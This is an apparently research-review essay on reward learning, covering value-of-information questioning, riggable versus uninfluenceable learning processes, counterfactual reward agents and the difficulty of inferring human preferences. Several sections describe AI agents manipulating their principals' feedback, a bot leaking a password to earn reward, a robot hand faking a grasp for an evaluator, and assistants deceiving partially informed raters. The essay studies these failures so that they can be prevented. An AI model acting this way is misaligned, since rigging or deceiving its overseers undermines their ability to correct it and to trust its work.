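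An agent that maximises information gain can choose questions that don't matter. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the principal wants diamonds, and thinks the principal is equally likely to prefer red rocks or blue ones. A truthful answer about colour provides 1 bit, while one about diamonds provides only 0.97. But if all the rocks within reach are grey, knowing the principal's favourite colour won't change what the agent does. A direct learning agent would assign no value to that answer and ask about diamonds.

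Information gain works better when the uncertainty is already concentrated on things that matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn from imperfect demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to the distance from people. Their method first sorts the task's features into those the person demonstrated well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, and the information-gain rule automatically picks pairs that differ in the neglected features.

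In simulations, this improved the reward of the robot's top-rated movements by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature it was unsure about, and they found the questions easier to answer. Explaining its uncertainty in this way is a benign way for the robot to make the data more informative. But in simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Merker and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the initial sorting carry over into the robot's beliefs.

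*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that learns people's values from surveys. It picks each question for what the answer would reveal about a person's responses to a chosen set of target questions, instead of trying to reduce all its uncertainty about that person. It can also stop early if the person's answers have been informative enough.

Other recent work weighs the value of an answer against the burden of getting it, as a direct learning agent would. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their expected regret is high. Expected regret is the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. For the agent that is 60% sure about diamonds, expected regret is 0.8, which is the most it would give up for a truthful answer. The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) calculates how much each question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty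 for asking, and asks the question with the highest result. If no question would improve the decision by more than the penalty, the agent acts without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to requests in ordinary language with a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, updates the weights for each answer, and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks a question only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer.

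In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that used information gain gave nearly as good answers but asked more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. The other methods did not adapt this way. Language models that only reasoned before replying rarely asked anything, and more reasoning did not help, seemingly because they used it to compose a better answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, so the results still need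 testing with real people. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead.

How much an agent is told its questions will burden the user has a large effect on what it does. In an experiment in *LHAW* (2026), a Claude model completed 64.9% of its task checkpoints when its instructions described a user who was waiting to answer questions, and 56% when they described a busy executive, though each question it asked the executive helped it more. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. Asking about one task can leave the person less able to help with the others, so an agent may do better to search for the missing information itself or work on something else while it waits.

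In REVOIR and *Value of Information*, the designer or user sets the penalty for asking a question. A direct learning agent could instead treat that penalty as part of θ*, and learn from the principal's reactions how unwelcome its questions are. It would ask less as it learned that the principal disliked interruptions, but only if its hypotheses included that possibility.

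## Learning the reward function versus influencing it

By Claim 4, a direct learning agent's only reason to influence the principal's data is to make them more informative. Other agents that learn their goal while pursuing it may do better by steering the evidence towards a candidate goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong named this "motivated value selection" in 2015.

An agent that learns by asking questions can influence what it learns in many ways. It can ask when the principal is tired, or ask the person whose answer best suits its current values. It can also choose which examples to ask about. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, so an agent that generalises from one of these cases can pick the one that better suits its values. In extreme cases it could threaten the principal, or take over the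 communication channel and write the answers itself. Designers can't avoid the problem by starting the agent without values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learning.

### Two conditions on a learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this worry into two formal conditions. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record is a history h, and each candidate reward function R assigns it a number R(h). A learning process is any rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each candidate after each complete history. Bayesian updating is one such rule, but so is "adopt whatever goal the last person named". The agent picks the policy π that maximises

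V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

As in Algorithm 4, it scores each history by what it would believe at the end of that history.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering facts about the environment. The agent has a prior over possible environments μ, each of which gives the probability of every observation after every action. The process is uninfluenceable if one can fix a probability P(R | μ) for each candidate in each environment so that, for every history,

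P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which μ it is in. The LessWrong post *uninfluenceable agents* starts from the same idea, that the agent's uncertainty about the right reward function should come only from its uncertainty about the initial state of the world.

The second condition is weaker. A learning process is unriggable if its expected outcome is the same whatever policy the agent follows. More exactly, the reward function that the agent expects to end up with on average,

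Σ_h P(h | past, π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R,

must not depend on π, whatever has happened so far. In other words, the agent can't push the average in a direction it prefers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof takes one substitution. Replacing P(R | h) with its definition gives

Σ_h P(h | past, π) × Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | past).

The average of the agent's future beliefs about μ equals its present belief, so the sum over histories and the policy both drop out of the expression.

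### The child and the parents

The running example in *Pitfalls* is a child who is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives 10, while the doctor reward function gives 1. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as final. Whether this is a good way to learn depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
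|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, with even odds | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact about the right career, and asking either of them reveals it.

When the parents answer independently, the child can't shift the odds, but there is still no fact about which career is right. Suppose there were one in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while still thinking this environment possible, so banking would have to be right there. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so medicine would have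 to be right there too, which is a contradiction.

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing new.

### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, though the counterpart may be defined over a different set of environments. The counterpart matches the original process in the probability of every observation and in the average reward function after every history, so the same policies are best for both.

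The Alignment Forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits to see which parent the child will ask, then possesses that parent and answers. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, exactly as with independent parents, but now the answer tells the child a fact, the ghost's opinion. The proof in *Pitfalls* can also keep the four original environments by using stranger reward functions. Where both parents would say "banker", the right function becomes 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, and where they would disagree it becomes 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the average of the functions for those two cases is exactly the banker function.

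The result shows that the child with independent parents acts as it should if there were a ghost, but it doesn't imply that there is one. The difference matters when the child gets new information. Suppose the child finds the father's diary and learns that he will say "doctor" with probability 0.9. Asking the father is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while asking the mother is still worth 5.5, so the child has a reason to avoid asking the father. The process was unriggable with independent parents only because both happened to have the same odds of giving each answer. If the child found the ghost's diary instead, the expected answers of both parents would change together and the process would stay unriggable.

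### Manipulation without rigging

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse which reward function it learns. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin decides its side. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses the button, it gets the reward when its opponent wins, and it can easily lose on purpose. Pressing the button therefore raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1, assuming an equal opponent and no draws.

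This process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, in which a ghost has decided which colour should win. The ghost sets the coin based on what the agent did with the button, so that the agent is always rewarded for that colour. Pressing the button and deliberately losing the game would then be a legitimate way to serve the ghost.

### Giving up reward under every candidate

Riggable processes allow worse behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both reward functions, earning 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while the father's leads to a reward of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward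 with certainty.

They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. If one policy is certain to beat another under every candidate, then each candidate has a threshold that every outcome of the better policy exceeds and no outcome of the worse policy reaches. The threshold for a mixture of candidates is the same mixture of their thresholds. In an unriggable process, both policies lead to the same mixture on average, and so to the same average threshold. The better policy's expected reward is above that average threshold and the worse policy's is below it, so the agent doesn't choose the worse policy.

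Any riggable process, on the other hand, is one relabelling of its reward functions away from this failure. If a process is riggable, there is a point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. One can replace these with functions that give the following rewards:

| | After action a | After action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Reward under R₂ | −1 | 0 |
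| Function the agent expects to learn | R₁ | R₂ |
| Reward the agent expects | 1 | 0 |

The agent takes action a, although a′ gives 1 more under both functions.

A small extension to a harmless system can make it riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting users into the private part of a forum if they know the password. The bot has nothing to manipulate while it only checks passwords or asks users for them. But Armstrong and colleagues note that a bot that can write messages could give a user the password while nominally asking for it, in order to earn reward for a correct entry.

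### The gridworld results

Armstrong and colleagues put the career example into a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one step west, the mother two steps east, money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it gives the two functions equal weight.

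For comparison, they trained a second agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, which they treated as the correct goal. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action through trial and error. They ran each setup 1,000 times.

| Prior | Standard agent's best policy | Its own estimate of its reward | Its correct reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
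| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, career unknown | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer perfectly, but under its rule the answer counts only if the agent has heard it. So it spends four extra moves asking a pointless question. The comparison agent uses the prediction and goes straight to the money. Going straight there is better under both reward functions, so the standard agent's detour is certain to lose reward.

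In the second row, the standard agent could predict that any question would turn it into a doctor, so it doesn't ask. It still counts the money at half value, for a total of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing, so the agent gets only the penalty for moving.

If the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then gets 9.7 or 0.7. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, so the average is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

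This last figure depends on the choice to treat the mother as right. If the father had been treated as right instead, the same behaviour would have been correct. The grid is also small enough to work out the best policies by hand, so the experiment mainly confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them.

### Why a direct learning agent meets the condition

*Pitfalls* and the reward tampering paper use different formalisms, but one can translate between them. An observation in *Pitfalls* corresponds to a state plus a piece of the principal's data. The learning process corresponds to the rule for inferring a reward function from the data. The environment μ corresponds to the reward tampering paper's environment combined with θ*, because μ must determine both what the principal will say and how objects move.

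For a direct learning agent, each possible environment therefore comes with its own θ*, and P(R | μ) is 1 for the reward function θ* specifies and 0 for all others, so the agent's posterior has the form that the definition of uninfluenceable learning requires. The process is therefore also unriggable, which means the agent's expected posterior equals its prior whatever policy it follows. This is conservation of expected evidence, which holds here because the agent uses a single joint model in which θ* is fixed before it acts. A direct learning agent that already knew both parents' answers would learn nothing by asking either of them, and would have no reason to prefer asking one over the other.

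In 2016, two alignment researchers disagreed about whether real systems would have these two properties. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, claimed that an agent built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would force people to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that no Bayesian agent would do this if people's values came causally before its actions. He argued that the agent's model either includes its influence on what people say, in which case a forced statement is not evidence, or omits it, in which case the agent has no reason to use force.

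In an example from the commenter jessicata, an agent assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. Afterwards, whether or not they received any, the person states their preference and is right 80% of the time. Giving the heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the agent doesn't do it.

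Now suppose the agent has a second, more accurate model that it uses only for prediction, and which predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The agent still interprets the statement with the first model, which raises the probability that they like it from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73. The agent therefore values giving the heroin at 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, and so gives it. The manipulation comes entirely from using one model to predict the evidence and another to interpret it. Christiano and jessicata both thought this was a strange way to build an agent.

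Armstrong answered that the objection concerned a different problem. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational, and predicts that someone will ask for more heroin after a forced dose, can conclude that this person likes heroin when someone forces it on them. The agent treats values as fixed and keeps its beliefs consistent, so under its own model it is learning, but its conclusion is false. The condition protects the principal only to the extent that the agent's model is correct. Armstrong also thought that most proposals for learning values failed to put them causally before the agent's actions.

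The agent's actions may change what the principal wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), in which the agent's action affects the next reward parameter as well as the next state. The parameter θ stands for everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting. A direct learning agent can't gain by changing θ*, but only because its designer assumed that θ* never changes.

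### Learning what the reward function would have been

Designers can also repair a riggable process. One algebraic repair adds a correction to the reward function after each action to cancel any shift in its expected value. This makes the process unriggable, but it can produce combinations such as 1.5R − 0.5R′ that nobody proposed as a goal.

The other repair makes any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function it would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on,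 the agent can still write in it but gains nothing by doing so.

In general, the designer picks a fixed policy π_safe and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) × P(R | h).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and on π_safe, but not on what the agent actually does. The comparison agent in the gridworld worked this way, with walking to the mother as its π_safe.

Everitt and Hutter give pseudocode for a version of this agent, which they call a counterfactual RF agent, as Algorithm 5. It keeps the implemented reward parameter θₜ, which the user updates over time, and it needs a prior over θ* and a model of how states and updates depend on θ* and the policy. To evaluate a policy π, it does the following:

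1. Simulate the rest of the episode under π, including the states and the changes to the implemented reward parameter.
2. Draw a θ* from the posterior, given the whole record of real and simulated events.
3. Go back to the initial state and simulate the implemented parameters that would have arisen at each step if the agent had followed π_safe all along and this θ* were true.
4. Add up the rewards of the future states from the first simulation, using the parameters from the second.

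One run gives a noisy score, so it is better to average many. The agent then acts on the policy with the highest score.

Suppose π_safe in the rocks-and-diamonds world is to walk to the user and stay there. Through exploration, the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, so it predicts that the user would have set the weights to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. Flipping the rock tile changes the implemented weight in the first simulation, but the score uses the weights from the second simulation, where every rock in the goal area still reduces the score by 1. The agent therefore delivers the diamond. It doesn't need to visit the user first, because it can already predict the weights the user would have set.

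If the agent is unsure what the user would have done, it has a reason to find out. In Claim 5, the counterpart of Claim 4, Everitt and Hutter state that, under similar assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about what that function would have been under π_safe.

The main advantage is that the agent can learn much of what it needs from experience. Unlike θ*, the implemented reward function is observable, so the agent can watch how the user changes it in different circumstances. θ* still appears in Algorithm 5, where it connects the real updates to the hypothetical ones. For this to work, the causal mechanisms behind the updates must be learnable, stable, and the same in the real and hypothetical worlds. The method can also require a lot of computation, as direct learning can.

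Much then depends on π_safe. Everitt and Hutter want a policy that influences the reward function as little as possible, so that the result shows what an unmanipulated user wants. Doing nothing is a natural choice, but a user may give little feedback to an idle agent. A policy devoted to learning would get more feedback, but if it pressured the user, the agent would take the answers given under pressure as its goal.

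The counterfactual agent may also ignore real updates. Suppose the agent knocks over a vase while carrying a diamond, and the user changes the reward function to penalise broken vases. Under π_safe the agent would have stood beside the user and the vase would not have broken, so the user might never have thought to make this change. In that case, the agent has no reason to follow the new rule. The agent is especially likely to ignore corrections that people make in response to its own mistakes.

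Accepting such corrections brings back the original problem. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Making it uninfluenceable therefore requires settling many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a way to accept changes at run time without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent them. When the agent receives a signal to switch from utility function u to v, it starts to maximise

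v − E[v | the switch happens] + E[u | the switch fails],

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The signal passes through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, which gives the last term a meaning. Suppose an agent expects 3 from collecting rocks if the switch fails, and 1 from collecting diamonds if it happens. After the switch it receives a fixed bonus of 3 − 1 = 2, so it expects a total of 3 either way and is indifferent.

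Before the signal arrives, this indifference makes the agent plan as though it will collect rocks forever, so it would crush the only diamond to gain even a slight advantage in collecting rocks. It may also neglect the equipment that delivers the signal, or build other agents without that equipment. Unlike a direct learning agent, it won't seek out the principal to learn what they want, because it gains nothing from the switch.

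## Specifying the likelihood of future data

The protection that consistent beliefs give the principal depends on the agent's model, and the hardest part of that model to get right is the likelihood,

P(dₜ₊₁ | θ*, sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each new piece of data given θ*, the state and the agent's action. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent cannot learn this function from data within its model, so the designer has to specify it.

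### What the designer has to supply

The likelihood needs a probability for every combination of parameter, state, action and datum. With 2 candidate parameters, 1,000 states, 5 actions and 10 possible answers, that makes 100,000 probabilities, so designers write a formula instead of a table.

The formula must cover actions that nobody has tried. Algorithm 4 scores every policy the agent could follow, so the agent must simulate how the principal would answer a plain question, a question asked at three in the morning, and a question that comes with a bribe. If the formula ignores the agent's action, all three answers count as equally good evidence.

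An agent can count the principal's answers to each kind of question, but this gives only the overall frequency of each answer. The likelihood must specify how that frequency depends on θ*. Suppose the agent asks 100 times which object to deliver and hears "rocks" 95 times. This result is equally likely whether the principal wants rocks and answers correctly 95% of the time or wants diamonds and answers wrongly 95% of the time.

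Observing more people doesn't establish whether the answer "rocks" indicates a desire for rocks or for diamonds. For any prior and likelihood that fit the answers of a whole population, swapping "wants rocks" and "wants diamonds" in both produces a model that gives every possible set of answers the same probability. The designer therefore has to specify the link between the word "rocks" and a desire for rocks.

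### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a stronger version of this point. It describes a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

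They assume that the agent already knows the person's entire policy, so it has nothing left to observe. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy under some planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and this sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), a distribution over the ways people turn wishes into actions.

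Amin and Singh's remedy of changing the environment does not necessarily resolve this ambiguity, because a planner can behave differently in each new environment. The agent's loss, measured against the best policy for a given reward function, can also be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent picks, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

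Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Besides the reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour, they consider four others:

| Planner | Reward function | What the person would be like |
|---|---|---|
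| Returns π regardless of the reward function | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Hates everything they do and does it anyway |
| The reasonable planner, applied to the negative of its input | The reasonable reward function with its sign reversed | Wants the opposite of what they seem to want |

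The first three pairs are close to the simplest possible. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields π, and this operation is short, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first three take only π and a few lines of code to specify. The fourth pair adds only two minus signs to the reasonable pair, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative.

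Planning is useless for a direct learning agent that gives equal probability to a reward function R and its negative, −R. The average reward of every state is then 0.5 × R − 0.5 × R = 0, so every policy has the same value.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such details. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, which people disagree about. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all results about program length depend somewhat on the programming language. However, the reversed-sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Counting a program's running time as well as its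 length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either.

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions to judge what people want.

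Observing a person's internal reasoning might help distinguish between reward functions that explain the same behavior. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and judge from the cards that she is probably winning, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and both explain the call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice's calculation used the cards or Bob's manner, but would need to know which parts of the calculation referred to each.

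### Labelled cases and shared biases

An agent that allows only for random mistakes can badly misread systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. An agent that attributes the delay to a bias toward short-term rewards might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

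Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using assumptions to get around the impossibility result. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows a reward function with the sign reversed, so they also assumed either that someone knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both versions on twelve simulated demonstrators in random 14 × 14 gridworlds. The demonstrators had six planning styles, such as short-sighted or overconfident, each with and without random noise. In the labelled version, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the unlabelled version, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

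| Method, all with the same kind of network | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from labelled tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result at work: without an assumption about competence, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

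The network was an imperfect planner, which reduced the reward it recovered. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 86% to 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning the biases. But their full results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9%, because it assumed optimal behaviour and did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators.

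Labelled cases still require outside knowledge, since somebody has to know what the person wanted. They also need to resemble the cases that matter. People may have different biases in different kinds of task, and labels collected from relaxed volunteers may be a poor guide to how someone behaves under pressure. This experiment used only simulated demonstrators.

A bias can make it easier to learn a person's reward function, provided the likelihood includes the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever their reward function, so their behaviour reveals nothing about it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for whichever of two rewards is larger for them, so their behaviour shows which one that is.

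### Behaviour as a choice between options

Most designers assume some version of Boltzmann-rational choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify it by imagining a person whose choices fall short of the best reward by ε on average. Of all the choice distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, so using it adds no further assumptions about the person's mistakes. If the options are worth +1 and −1 and the average shortfall is 0.1, the person must choose wrongly 5% of the time, which corresponds to a rationality parameter of β ≈ 1.47. But people's mistakes do have patterns, and a learner that uses this formula will attribute those patterns to the reward function.

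Jeon and colleagues extend the formula from actions to almost anything a person might do. The designer specifies a set C of options that the person chose from, and a "grounding" ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The likelihood of choosing option c is then

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ_b exp(β R(ψ(b); θ)),

where the sum runs over all options b in C, and R(ψ(c); θ) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

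In a comparison, the options are explicit because the robot shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given the robot's arm. For each push, the grounding smoothly bends the robot's original path to pass through the arm's new position. Silence is also a choice if the person could have switched the robot off, and letting it continue indicates that they prefer its plan to having it stop where it is.

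Each use of the formula assumes something about the principal's options, knowledge and honesty:

| Data | Options | Knowledge | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the principal could have done | How the environment responds to each action | The principal acts for the result and is not putting on a show |
| Comparison | The two courses of behaviour shown | What happened in both | The principal names the one they prefer |
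| Correction | Every possible push | How the robot will adjust the rest of its path | The principal pushes towards the path they want |
| Silence | Switching the robot off or letting it continue | What the robot is about to do | The principal would step in if they objected |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot could understand | What the robot will take each one to allow | The principal asks for what they want |

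A mistake about any of these can change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent is pushing a rock towards the goal area and thinks delivering it is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Stopping is worth 0, β = 1, and the principal does nothing. The formula gives silence a probability of 0.73 if the principal likes rocks and 0.27 if they don't, so the agent becomes 73% sure that rocks are good. If the principal is looking away half the time, and the agent takes this into account, the figure falls to 58%. If the off switch is out of reach, silence was the only option and the agent should stay at 50%. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit option sets are risky because nobody observes them, so the designer may get them wrong.

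Correctly modeling what else a person could have said can also prevent overly literal readings of their instructions. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still could have asked for that directly. Their choice of other words is evidence that they want it to move.

An agent can combine several kinds of data by multiplying their likelihoods, if the data are independent given θ*. In Jeon and colleagues' gridworld tests, demonstrations were the most useful at first, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. The independence assumption fails when the principal decides which kind of feedback to give. In one experiment, a simulated person could correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava and the person switched the robot off, a robot that considered the rejected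 corrections became more confident that lava was bad. But if the person had chosen the kind of feedback at random, this inference made the robot's beliefs much worse.

*MAVRL* (2026) infers a single reward function from several types of feedback, each with its own likelihood, and finds that combining them improves the inferred rewards and the resulting behaviour. Its feedback was synthetic, however, and feedback simulated from the designer's formula cannot show whether that formula is wrong about people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on people other than themselves. In the paper's own user study, people often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar rewards in the environment, which the simulated raters did not do.

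Other work makes the rationality level β more flexible. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common approach gives each annotator their own β but keeps it the same in every context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets rationality vary with the context, learns it jointly with the reward, and proves that the procedure converges. Joint learning is possible because the designer has already fixed the form of the choice rule. Varying β changes how noisy people's choices are, but doesn't describe a consistent bias. If annotators favour long answers out of habit, much of that bias may end up in the reward function.

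*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that assign a single β to a whole scenario. If a scenario tends to trigger a bias, these methods give less weight to every response, including those from people who avoided the bias. The paper argues for considering each specific response instead. This uses the data better, but the designer must specify which responses look biased, which is another normative assumption.

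### What the principal saw

The formula also assumes that people evaluate what actually happened, but they can only evaluate what they think happened. In a 2017 case, a simulated robot hand moved between a camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the human evaluator approved.

Suppose the agent delivers a diamond with a rock hidden behind it. It knows diamonds are worth +1 and gives equal probability to rocks being worth +1 and −1. The principal, who sees only the diamond, says they prefer this delivery to an empty goal area. The delivery is worth 2 if rocks are good and 0 if they are bad. With β = 1, an agent that assumes the principal saw everything expects this answer with probability 0.88 if rocks are good and 0.50 if they are bad, so it becomes 64% sure that rocks are good. An agent that knows the principal saw only the diamond uses a value of 1 in both cases.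 It expects the answer with probability 0.73 either way, so it learns nothing about rocks.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training a language assistant on feedback from people who see only part of the situation can lead it to deceive them or go to excessive lengths to make its work look good. In small experiments, modelling what the evaluators could see improved performance. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory by representing an evaluator's belief about the AI's behaviour as a list of features with different strengths, and assigning the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. In the 2017 case, the approval would count in favour of holding the ball.

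This gives the designer more work, since the likelihood now has to specify what the principal believes as well as how they choose. But the principal's beliefs about events are easier to investigate than their values. A designer knows where the camera was pointing, and can ask evaluators what they think happened and compare their answers with the record.

### Answers the agent has induced

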